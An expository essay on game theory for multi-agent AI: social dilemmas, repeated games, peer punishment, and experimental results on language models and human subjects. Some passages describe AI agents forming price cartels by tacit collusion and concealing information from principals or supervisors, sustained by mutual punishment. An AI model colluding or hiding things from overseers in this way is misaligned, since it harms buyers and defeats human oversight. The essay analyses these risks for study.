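# Individual and collective rationality among AI agents, and the limits of peer punishment

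## How choices that are rational for each agent can be bad for all

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that chooses actions over many steps to pursue an objective. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. When an agent works alone, the main concern is whether it does what its principal meant. When many agents trade in the same market or draw on the same resource, the result for each depends on what all of them do. A second concern is then that each agent can choose well given its own objective, yet their combined choices may leave every principal, or people outside the group, worse off than they needed to be.

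People have long faced social dilemmas, situations in which each person does best by an action that leaves everyone worse off when all take it. The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known case in a 1968 article on "the tragedy of the commons". Fishermen as a group, for example, would gain from catching less tuna, but a single boat that holds back hardly changes the stock and bears the whole loss of income itself. CORE Econ's *Social interactions*, a unit of an economics textbook, lists some of the solutions people have found: government quotas on cod, a tax on landfill, and a centuries-old water court in Valencia whose rulings farmers almost always obey, though they have no legal force. Another is punishment by peers. Whether any such measure would restrain AI agents depends first on what kind of situation the agents are in, and game theory provides the terms for describing it.

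### The prisoner's dilemma

A game, in this sense, is a list of players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, and the payoff that each receives for every combination of actions. The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose once and at the same time. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
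|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. But if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

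Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Formally, a combination of strategies s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′, uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(s′, s*₋ᵢ), where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s*₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. This condition does not require the outcome to be good for any player. Mutual cooperation does not meet it, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

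Self-interested choices can also be good for everyone. CORE Econ describes two farmers, Anil, whose land suits cassava, and Bala, whose land suits rice. Each has a dominant strategy, which is to grow the crop that suits his land. When both do so, they earn 4 each, more than either could get from any other combination. The farmers are as self-interested as the players in the prisoner's dilemma, but they face different payoffs.

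### A common pot

Most of the cases that matter involve more than two parties. In a public goods game players keep tokens or put them in a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Take four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so that every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four. A player who contributes c tokens, when the group contributes C in all, ends with 20 − c + 0.4C. If each player either gives everything or keeps everything, there are five possible results:

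| Players who keep their tokens | Payoff of each keeper | Payoff of each contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32 | 128 |
| 1 | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| 2 | 36 | 16 | 104 |
| 3 | 28 | 8 | 92 |
| 4 | 20 | – | 80 |

A contributor who switches to keeping gains 12 however many others contribute (from 32 to 44 if all three others do, from 24 to 36 if two do, and so on), so keeping is dominant. A player who does this is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing to it. If all four follow the same reasoning, each gains 12 from their own switch but loses 8 from each of the other three, and ends up with 20 instead of 32.

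The lone free-rider gains 12, while the other three players lose 8 each, or 24 in total. An action or outcome is negative-sum when, as here, the losses to some are larger than the gains to others. The dilemma exists only because a token returns less than 1 to its owner (0.4) but more than 1 to the whole group (1.6). Selfish players would contribute if each token returned more than 1 to its owner, and nobody should contribute if it returned less than 1 to the group.

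In a zero-sum conflict, by contrast, cooperation cannot make both players better off. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gave language models one version in which the winner gets 20 dollars and the loser 10. Every outcome pays 30 dollars in total, so no outcome is better for both players than another.

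Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Drivers who have not settled on a side of the road may crash, but none of them gains by driving against the traffic, so a convention or one believable message is enough to coordinate them. A promise to contribute in the public goods game is not enough, because the player who made it still gains 12 by breaking it. The stag hunt is closer to the border between miscoordination and conflict. Two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes alone gets nothing, and a hare is safe. In *CoopEval*, an experimental comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly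 missed the better equilibrium even in the stag hunt.

### Depletion, cartels and concealment

Three harms recur in the evidence on AI agents. The first is depletion of a commons, in which agents together take from a shared stock faster than it renews itself, until little or nothing is left. This has the structure of the public goods game, with restraint in place of contributions. The second is a cartel, a group of sellers who hold prices above the competitive level, either by explicit agreement or through tacit collusion, which involves no such agreement. The third is concealment, in which an agent withholds or misstates something that its principal, a trading partner or a supervisor needs to know to decide well. Concealment can also be a dilemma, because a seller who admits a defect loses the sale to a rival who hides one, and when all sellers hide defects, buyers stop believing any of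 them.

The cartel is an awkward fit in this list because its harm comes from cooperation. Sellers face a social dilemma in which each gains by undercutting the rest, but all earn less when all undercut. Competition serves buyers because sellers usually fail to solve that dilemma. A cartel solves it at the expense of buyers, who lose more than the sellers gain because the high price also prevents some purchases that would have benefited both sides. So cooperation among agents is not always good, and whether a sanction that holds a group together is welcome depends on what the group is doing. Hammond and colleagues accordingly treat collusion as a separate failure from conflict. Conitzer and Oesterheld, whose research programme aims to make AI systems cooperate, acknowledge in a footnote that cooperation can be harmful, and add that some proposals for AI safety rely on competition between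 AI systems.

### Agents with almost the same goal

AI agents can be unsafe together even when they have nearly the same good objective. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality is the lower of the two numbers, and this is all that humanity cares about in the example. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a private bonus. The bonus is 4 for the agent that chose the lower number and 0 for the other, or 2 for each if they tie.

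If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other falls to 6. If the other also drops to 6, both get 8, but either could then get 9 by dropping to 5. At any level k above 0, a tie gives each agent k + 2, while an agent that undercuts by one gets k + 3 and leaves the other with k − 1. Each cut therefore gains the agent that makes it 1 and loses the other 3. Unequal choices do not last either, because the agent with the higher number does better by lowering it. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, the worst quality, where each gets 2 and an agent that moved up to 1 would get nothing.

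The agents choose only once, so they need not act out these steps. A perfectly rational agent would reason through them, provided it knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This is a strong assumption, but Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that typical learning algorithms that adjust only to their own payoffs would converge to the same outcome without this reasoning.

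The result does not depend on the private extra of 4 being large relative to the quality scale, which ends at 7. If quality runs from 0 to 700 and the extra stays at 4, the agents' objectives are almost identical, but undercutting by one still gains exactly 1 at every tie above the bottom. The agents still finish with 2 each, now instead of 702, so the loss is a hundred times larger.

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced this game in 1994 as the Traveler's Dilemma. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) recounts his version, in which two travellers report the value of identical antiques to an airline manager. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) instead describes two sellers who each pick a price from 2 to 5 dollars, with the cheaper seller taking business from the other. Adding 2 to every payoff in that paper's table gives the matching part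 of the quality table, so the incentives are the same. But moving to the lowest option harms users in the service story, while in the price story it is ordinary competition and benefits buyers. The two players' payoffs don't show whether the outcome is good or bad for other people.

### Whose rationality

"Rational" has so far meant only that an agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff by its own objective, so the payoffs must include everything that the objective counts. An agent that gives weight to what others receive is playing a different game. In the public goods example, contributing a token leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and gives the other three 1.2 tokens between them. An agent that values their tokens at more than half its own would therefore contribute regardless of what the others did.

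An agent's objective may also differ from its principal's interest. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined agents that query a language model for how much a person would pay for an item. The difference between two such amounts should match the payment that would make the person indifferent to exchanging the items. The researchers concluded that no single utility function (a consistent scale of value) could faithfully summarise the answers. An agent that relies on these answers may bargain hard for something its principal does not want. Even a perfect match between agent and principal would not remove the dilemma, because, as Hammond and colleagues stress, agents that serve their principals faithfully will still conflict where the principals' interests diverge.

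It is also unclear whether a language model maximises anything. On simple comparisons, models' choices look fairly consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored them between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), although the same models broke another axiom, that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking per model and subject predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing, across seven models, though the paper's larger claim is that such preferences do not carry over into behaviour. Other studies found less consistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found no model whose moral choices stayed transitive across all 12 sets of cases, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model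 preferences* (2026) rules out the explanation that inconsistencies are just noise around one ranking. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency rather than consistent bias. They tested models from 2025 on tasks with known right answers, so the finding applies more to long assignments than to a single strategic choice.

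How much this matters depends on the game. Equilibrium in matching pennies requires a player to randomise, and Foster found that models do this poorly. When he raised the prize for one action fourfold, the six models he tested chose that action in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, although the equilibrium rate is half (96 per cent of human subjects had made the same mistake). With equal prizes, one of the models, Gemma 4, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. The prisoner's dilemma is much easier, since a player only has to notice that one action is better whatever the other player does. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot social dilemmas, and the modern ones defected nearly every time; only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The prediction of mutual defection can therefore hold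 even when models are quite inconsistent, at least where they are told to be selfish and the payoffs are in plain view. In the price game, which takes several steps of reasoning, Kundu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini chose the lowest price only 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

The Nash equilibrium assumes that the others' choices stay fixed while one player considers a change. This is more doubtful for machines than for people, because two agents may run on the same model and reach the same decision for the same reasons. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its double will do, and so cooperate. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause its double's and defecting still gives a higher payoff. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their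 own. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with the switch complete somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. This is an exception to the standard analysis, but a fragile one, since some models cooperated just as readily when the similarity score came from random die rolls, and cooperation fell when a third player joined.

Principals also choose which agents to use, and if they favour those that score better, selfish agents can replace cooperative ones. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal shares of their six models and shifted over 1,000 steps towards those that scored better. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when all defect and 1 the payoff when all cooperate, the average payoff fell from 0.072 to 0.021, and more cooperative agents such as GPT-4o disappeared. The drop is small because most of the models were already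 defecting at the start, and given the reported error it could be even smaller. Each game was a single encounter, so a player who lost out to a defector could not respond in a later round.

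## When the threat of punishment makes cooperation rational

Players who expect to meet again can base their choices on what happened in earlier rounds. A player tempted to defect then has to weigh the immediate gain against how the others will respond. The harshest response is a strategy game theorists call grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects in every later round.

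### How much the future has to count

Let T be the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection, with T > R > P. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The round after that has a weight of δ², and so on. Cooperation in every round is therefore worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

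R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that cheats gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, and at a discount factor of 0.5 those later losses are worth 2 today. With the payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, cheating gains only 1 and the threshold drops to 1/3.

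Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who each expect the other to defect will still defect, however patient they are. Below the threshold, players cannot sustain cooperation at all. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting in every round is the only equilibrium at any discount factor below 1/2. At 1/2, many other equilibria appear.

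The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be a next round. A player who cares about tomorrow as much as today, but has only an even chance of meeting the same partner again, has a discount factor of 0.5. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, neither can be deterred from defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin describe how cooperation can still last through most of a long game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will retaliate even at a loss to itself. An ordinary selfish player then has a reason to maintain a reputation for retaliating in the same way.

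Punishment also does not have to be permanent. Suppose both players defect for k rounds after a cheat and then start cooperating again. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the cheat loses 2 in each of those rounds, so cooperation requires δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. One round of punishment deters only a player who does not discount future payoffs. Two rounds require a discount factor of about 0.62 and three rounds about 0.54, compared with 0.5 for permanent punishment. Most of the deterrent effect comes from the first few rounds, and a short punishment does less damage if it starts by mistake.

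### The price of punishing one member of a group

In theory, grim trigger also works in groups. In the four-player public goods game, a lone free-rider gets 44 instead of 32 in one round, then 20 in every round after cooperation collapses. The threshold is (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), again 0.5. But each contributor loses as much from the collapse as the free-rider, and a single mistake triggers it. If each player accidentally fails to contribute in one round out of a hundred, everyone contributes in 96 per cent of rounds in a group of four, but in only 37 per cent in a group of 100.

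Peer punishment avoids this by directing the loss at the free-rider, but someone has to spend tokens to impose it. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, spending four cancels the free-rider's gain of 12, and spending slightly more leaves the free-rider worse off than if they had contributed. After losing 12, the free-rider still has 32, more than the 24 that each contributor has. Deterrence only requires that offenders end up no better off than if they had complied, even if they still have more than the others.

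Punishment is itself negative-sum. The four tokens spent and the 12 removed are both lost, so the group's total falls from 116 to 100. A group recovers such a loss only if behaviour changes afterwards. If everyone believes the threat of punishment, nobody has to carry it out and no tokens are lost.

The cost to each contributor depends on how many others already comply:

| Free-riders | Tokens needed to cancel all their gains | Contributors left to pay | Cost to each | Contributor's payoff before paying |
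|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 8 |

A group in which most people contribute can therefore deter a lone free-rider with little spending. A single contributor among three free-riders doesn't have enough resources to punish them all, even by spending everything. The same punishment rule can thus sustain cooperation in a group that already cooperates, yet fail to establish it in one that doesn't.

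### Why each prefers that another should punish

In a single encounter, punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and brings nothing in return, so a selfish player would not punish, and a selfish free-rider would know this. Economists call a threat non-credible if carrying it out would not be in the threatener's interest when the time came. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that excludes such threats.

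Repeating the game gives the contributors a reason to punish. If punishment persuades the free-rider to contribute from the next round on, each of the other three gains 8 a round, twice what one of them would give up by punishing alone. But a contributor who lets someone else punish gains the same 8 and gives up nothing, which is called second-order free-riding. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as itself a public good, so cooperators who do not punish can exploit those who do.

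The problem gets worse as the group grows. With 100 players and the multiplier still at 1.6, one person's 20 tokens return only 0.32 tokens to each member. A punisher must now spend about 6.6 tokens to cancel the gain from free-riding, and a lone punisher would need more than 20 rounds of better behaviour from the free-rider to recover them.

Coordination can remove much of this difficulty. Suppose that each of the three contributors promises to pay a third of the four tokens, but only if the other two pay as well. A contributor who backs out saves 1.33 tokens but loses 8 a round, because the punishment no longer happens. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles that uses a similar idea. In the model, each punisher loses less as more join in, since an outnumbered target is unlikely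 to hit back, and the punishment may be gossip or shunning rather than force. Coordination does less to draw in people who are not needed. If 30 punishers are enough in a group of 100, the other 70 can still stay out.

Punishers can also benefit through reputation. Bowles and Gintis's *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* lists the proposal that punishing is a costly signal of the punisher's quality, which makes others more eager to deal with them. This only helps where others can see who punished. Bowles and Gintis favour a different explanation, that many people are disposed to punish those who break the group's norms, even when they lose by doing so.

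Evolution could favour a disposition to punish free-riders more easily than one to cooperate regardless. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) point out in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that the disadvantage of punishing shrinks as free-riders become rarer, while the disadvantage of contributing does not. In the public goods example, a contributor gives up 12 tokens however many free-riders there are. A punisher gives up more than other contributors only when there are free-riders to punish, so punishers are at only a slight disadvantage in a group with few free-riders.

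The group could also punish those who fail to punish. A contributor who skips their share of the four tokens saves 1.33, and the others can remove that gain by spending only 0.44 between them. Skipping a share of that 0.44 saves even less. The savings shrink quickly but never reach zero, so a strictly selfish player still has a reason to leave the next level of punishment to others. Henrich and Boyd argue that adding further levels therefore only moves the same problem to the next level. In practice, it is also hard to identify those who would fail to punish, because nobody has occasion to punish when everyone contributes.

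Fudenberg and Maskin find the same regress in theory. If players punish only because they fear further punishment, then with discounting the penalties may have to become more severe at each level, and their severity is limited. Their solution for groups is to reward punishers. After the punishment phase, players who carried it out receive slightly higher payoffs, and those who shirked miss this reward. The group must therefore be able to reward members separately, which is impossible if everyone's payoffs always rise and fall together.

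Under a binding contract, punishment doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 each, mutual defection pays −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the victim gets −3. The players first agree that a defector will pay 1.5 to a cooperator. A lone defector now gets −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. A cooperator facing a defector also gets −1.5, which is better than the −2 from defecting, so cooperation becomes dominant. The fine passes from one player to the other, so it doesn't reduce their total payoff. The researchers prove that if agents can fully observe the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest total payoff, although the agent that proposes the contract may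 keep the whole improvement. In their model the contract changes the agents' rewards automatically, and no agent can break it. Outside a model, a contract needs an enforcer, and a group that depends on peer punishment doesn't have one.

### When cheating is hard to see

All of this assumes that defections come to light. If the other player notices a defection only with probability q, the cheat faces the later losses only with that probability, and under grim trigger the threshold becomes

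δ ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + q(R − P)).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability of detection. It is 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.67 if it happens half the time and 0.91 if it happens one time in ten. Fines also have to grow as detection becomes less likely. In the public goods game, contributors who catch a free-rider half the time must remove 24 tokens to cancel an expected gain of 12, which costs them eight tokens instead of four.

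Cartels are the classic case. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) observed that secret undercutting is profitable, so every cartel has to police its members. If a rival has probability p of hearing about a price cut to one customer, it has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of hearing about at least one of the cuts made to n customers. When p is 0.01, this is 63 per cent with 100 customers and over 99.99 per cent with 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartels to hold their prices for many small buyers but cut them for a few large ones. He also noted that governments help cartels by opening sealed bids in public, because every seller can then see who undercut the agreed price.

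Sellers often see only indirect signs of cheating, such as customers leaving for a rival. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this with playing dice against an opponent who may be cheating. If a player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 loses 20, luck alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in twelve. Luck could hardly explain losing 400 rounds in 1,000, though the proportion is the same. Sellers who wait for more evidence can therefore be surer whether a rival is cheating, but waiting also gives a cheat more time to profit.

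Agents that punish on weak evidence will sometimes punish the innocent. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which can fall because a firm produced too much or because demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, whatever the cause, they all go back to competing for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

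In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms go through with them because, if they excused low prices, nothing would deter them from overproducing. No firm gains by leaving the punishment to others (second-order free-riding), because competing is each firm's best choice once the others compete. In one illustration, the chance of triggering a price war is 2.5 per cent a week and each war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then cooperates for an average of 40 weeks between wars and spends a fifth of its time in price wars. Green and Porter report that these figures are close to estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

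The firms in this model cannot pick out a suspect, because extra output from any of them lowers the price in the same way. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that Stigler considered the reverse case, where prices are hidden but sales are public, so a seller whose sales jump is an obvious suspect. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994) show in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that sufficiently patient players can sustain the full range of cooperative outcomes, even when they cannot see each other's actions directly, if, for any two players, a deviation by one leaves a different statistical pattern from a deviation by the other.

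### Harmful arrangements that punishment also protects

The discount-factor condition includes only the payoffs of the players, not the effects on anyone outside the game. If T is a seller's profit from undercutting its rivals, R its profit from a shared high price and P its profit under competition, the same inequality shows when a cartel will hold, regardless of what buyers lose. It also applies to agents that agree to hide something from a supervisor, and it leaves out the supervisor's losses in the same way.

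The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it. Each player has a reservation value, the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin start from, any average payoffs that the game can produce can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided that every player gets more than its reservation value and is patient enough. The proof uses the same device as grim trigger. If one player departs from the arrangement that produces these payoffs, the others hold it to its reservation value from then on, and a patient player would lose more from this than it could gain by departing.

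Many arrangements are possible. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, the floor is 1. Two players could cooperate in three rounds out of four and have one openly exploit the other in the fourth, which would give them averages of 3.5 and 2.25. The exploited player accepts this because refusing would bring only 1 a round.

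New ways of punishing reduce the payoff a player can guarantee, which makes worse arrangements possible. In the public goods game without fines, a player can always secure 20 tokens by keeping them. With the one-for-three fine, three players can demand that the fourth contribute alone, which gives them 28 each and leaves the fourth with 8. If the fourth refuses, they can impose a fine of just over 12, which also leaves the fourth with about 8. The three would spend about four tokens in total on the fine, the same amount that would have deterred a free-rider.

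In 2023, the blogger jessicata gave an extreme example in *Hell is game theory folk theorems*. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. They all want it cooler, but everyone sets 99 because if anyone chooses a lower number, all set 100 in the next round. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees now but makes it a degree hotter in the next round, so a patient prisoner keeps the dial at 99.

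Several readers objected that nobody would behave like this, and two of their arguments have merit. A prisoner who keeps to 99 but never joins in the punishment does just as well as the rest, so prisoners have no incentive to commit to punishing until someone deviates. And if two prisoners set their dials to 30 and stay there, the temperature is 98.6 even while all the others punish them, so the two are better off than before. This kind of joint deviation is harder at less extreme settings, which is consistent with the claim of a reply, *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*. At 80 degrees, 29 prisoners would have to deviate together to gain. The folk theorem shows which arrangements could last once everybody expects them. It gives no reason to think that players with identical interests would start with a bad one, though sellers in a cartel have a clear reason to start with the arrangement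 they choose.

### Five conditions for deterrence

Together, these works imply that punishment deters an agent only under five conditions, though no single work proves this as a theorem.

1. The others detect the act. The required discount factor rises towards 1 as the chance of detection falls towards zero, and some agents may pay to avoid detection.

2. They can trace the act to an agent that persists. Otherwise the penalty falls on the whole group, as in Green and Porter's price wars, or on an identity that the offender has dropped. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 but in each round has an even chance of returning under a new name. The punishment then carries only the weight it would have at a discount factor of 0.45, which is too low in the game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1.

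3. That agent has something to lose. Its outside option is what it can get if others refuse to cooperate with it or punish it. If this is as good as what it gets from cooperating, a threat to exclude or punish it has no effect, which matters most when agents differ greatly in power.

4. The others can impose the loss at a cost they can bear. When one token removes three, cancelling a gain of 12 takes four tokens. When one token removes only one, it takes 12, half of what each contributor has left after a single player free-rides.

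5. They are willing to impose it. A selfish punisher needs a large enough share of the benefit, a pact in which its part is essential, a reputation to gain or a penalty for standing aside. People often punish without any of these, even in laboratory games with strangers they will not meet again.

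## What experiments with people show about peer punishment

People in laboratory experiments regularly pay to punish strangers, which selfish players would not do. Their punishment often raises cooperation, but it can also use up everything the group gains, harm the wrong people or start a feud.

### Fees and fines in a shared commons

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another and groups that could do both. Each of eight players divided tokens between a market that paid a fixed 5 cents a token and a common pool, where the return per token fell as the group invested more. According to Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the group would earn the most by investing a total of 36 tokens in the pool, while the Nash equilibrium was 64, or eight each.

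If everyone plays selfishly, the group puts 64 tokens in the pool and captures about 40 per cent of the gain it could make at the optimum of 36. The return per token falls in a straight line, so the group's gain over the fixed market is proportional to X(72 − X), where X is the total number of tokens in the pool. This product is 1,296 at 36 tokens and 512 at 64. Above 72 tokens, the group earns less than if it had put nothing in the pool.

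Groups whose members had 10 tokens each came close to this prediction, with 37 per cent of the maximum. Members with 25 tokens each could overuse the pool far more, and did. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports what happened when the experimenters changed the rules for these richer groups:

| Rules for groups with 25 tokens each | Share of maximum gain | After fees and fines |
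|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% | – |
| Fines only | 39% | improvement wiped out |
| Repeated discussion only | 62% | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Group agreed its own fines (4 groups) | 93% | 90% |
| Group declined to agree fines (2 groups) | 56% | – |

A player paid between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another. Players fined more when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to the fee, and they mostly fined heavy users of the pool. But in what Ostrom calls "blind revenge", a few players who had been fined retaliated against light users, guessing that these were the people who had fined them.

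Talking did more than fining, although in theory a promise that nobody enforces is worthless. One likely reason is that discussion gave each group an agreed number of tokens, so everyone knew what a fine was for. The 93 per cent figure calls for some caution, because only six groups could design their own fines, and the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a similar result from a later experiment, a game in which players steered figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared stock. Punishment without communication did not increase the total harvest.

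Fines imposed from outside did worse still in a field experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), which Ostrom recounts. In five Colombian villages, people who lived off local resources played a harvesting game and could talk between rounds. In five others, the experimenters set a limit on harvesting, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone caught over the limit. The villagers under this rule harvested more than those who could talk. Ostrom takes this as a sign that outside regulation crowds out voluntary restraint. The low chance of inspection would also explain the larger harvests, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations because only one set of villages could talk.

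### Strangers who pay to punish

In the commons experiments, the same people played together for an unknown number of rounds, so a punisher could hope to gain later. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, removed that incentive. They had 112 students in Zurich play a public goods game with the same group size and payoffs as the earlier example, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Everyone knew which round was the last. In one version ("strangers"), the computer formed new groups every round. In the other ("partners"), the groups stayed the same, but the screen listed the other three members' contributions in random order, so nobody could track another member from round to round.

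After seeing the contributions, players could assign each other punishment points. Each point took 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. The first point against a given player cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. A lone free-rider in an otherwise fully cooperative group earns 44 tokens. One point from each of the other three players removes 13.2 of these, slightly more than the 12 the free-rider gained by not contributing.

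| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped in the first round after punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, which suggests that players expected free-riders to be punished even before they had seen it happen. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of partners contributed everything, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it.

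Players also gave more punishment points to a player the further that player's contribution fell below the others' average. Partners who had been punished for contributing less than everything raised their contribution in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Among strangers the figures were 78 per cent and 3.8 tokens, and the increase benefited a different group from the one that had paid for the punishment.

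In Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), no two of the 240 students were in the same group more than once. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Over six rounds, 84 per cent of participants punished somebody at least once. In about three quarters of all punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less than average. The researchers attributed the punishment to anger, since participants who read descriptions of free-riding said that it would make them angry and expected others to be angry with them if they free-rode.

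### Moving to the group that punishes

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach studied populations of 12 players over 30 rounds. Before each round, every player chose between a group with no sanctions and a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. At first only about a third chose the group with sanctions. By the end almost everyone had joined it, and they contributed nearly all their tokens, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nothing.

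The original study had 84 participants. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, published in 2023, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. Five laboratories met the preset criteria for a successful replication, and the other two had weaker results in the same direction. The experiment does not isolate the effect of punishment, because the successful group could also hand out rewards. It does show how an outside option can lose its value. Free-riders could always move to the group without sanctions, but they had nobody to exploit there once the contributors had left.

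### Punishing cooperators and hitting back

The Zurich students punished free-riders, but students elsewhere often punished people who contributed. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), call this antisocial punishment, and found it in many of the 16 cities where they ran the same game. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some cities players punished high contributors about as heavily as low ones, and there punishment could fail to raise contributions at all. (When Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave a version of this game to language models, their contributions stayed flat or rose where people's declined.)

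Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and in places where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare-dodging. A correlation across 16 groups of students can't show which of these factors matters, or whether either causes antisocial punishment. In the Zurich experiment, a few players also punished high contributors. Fehr and Gächter used a questionnaire to look into why, and found several possible reasons, including wanting to earn more than the others and wanting revenge on those most likely to have punished them.

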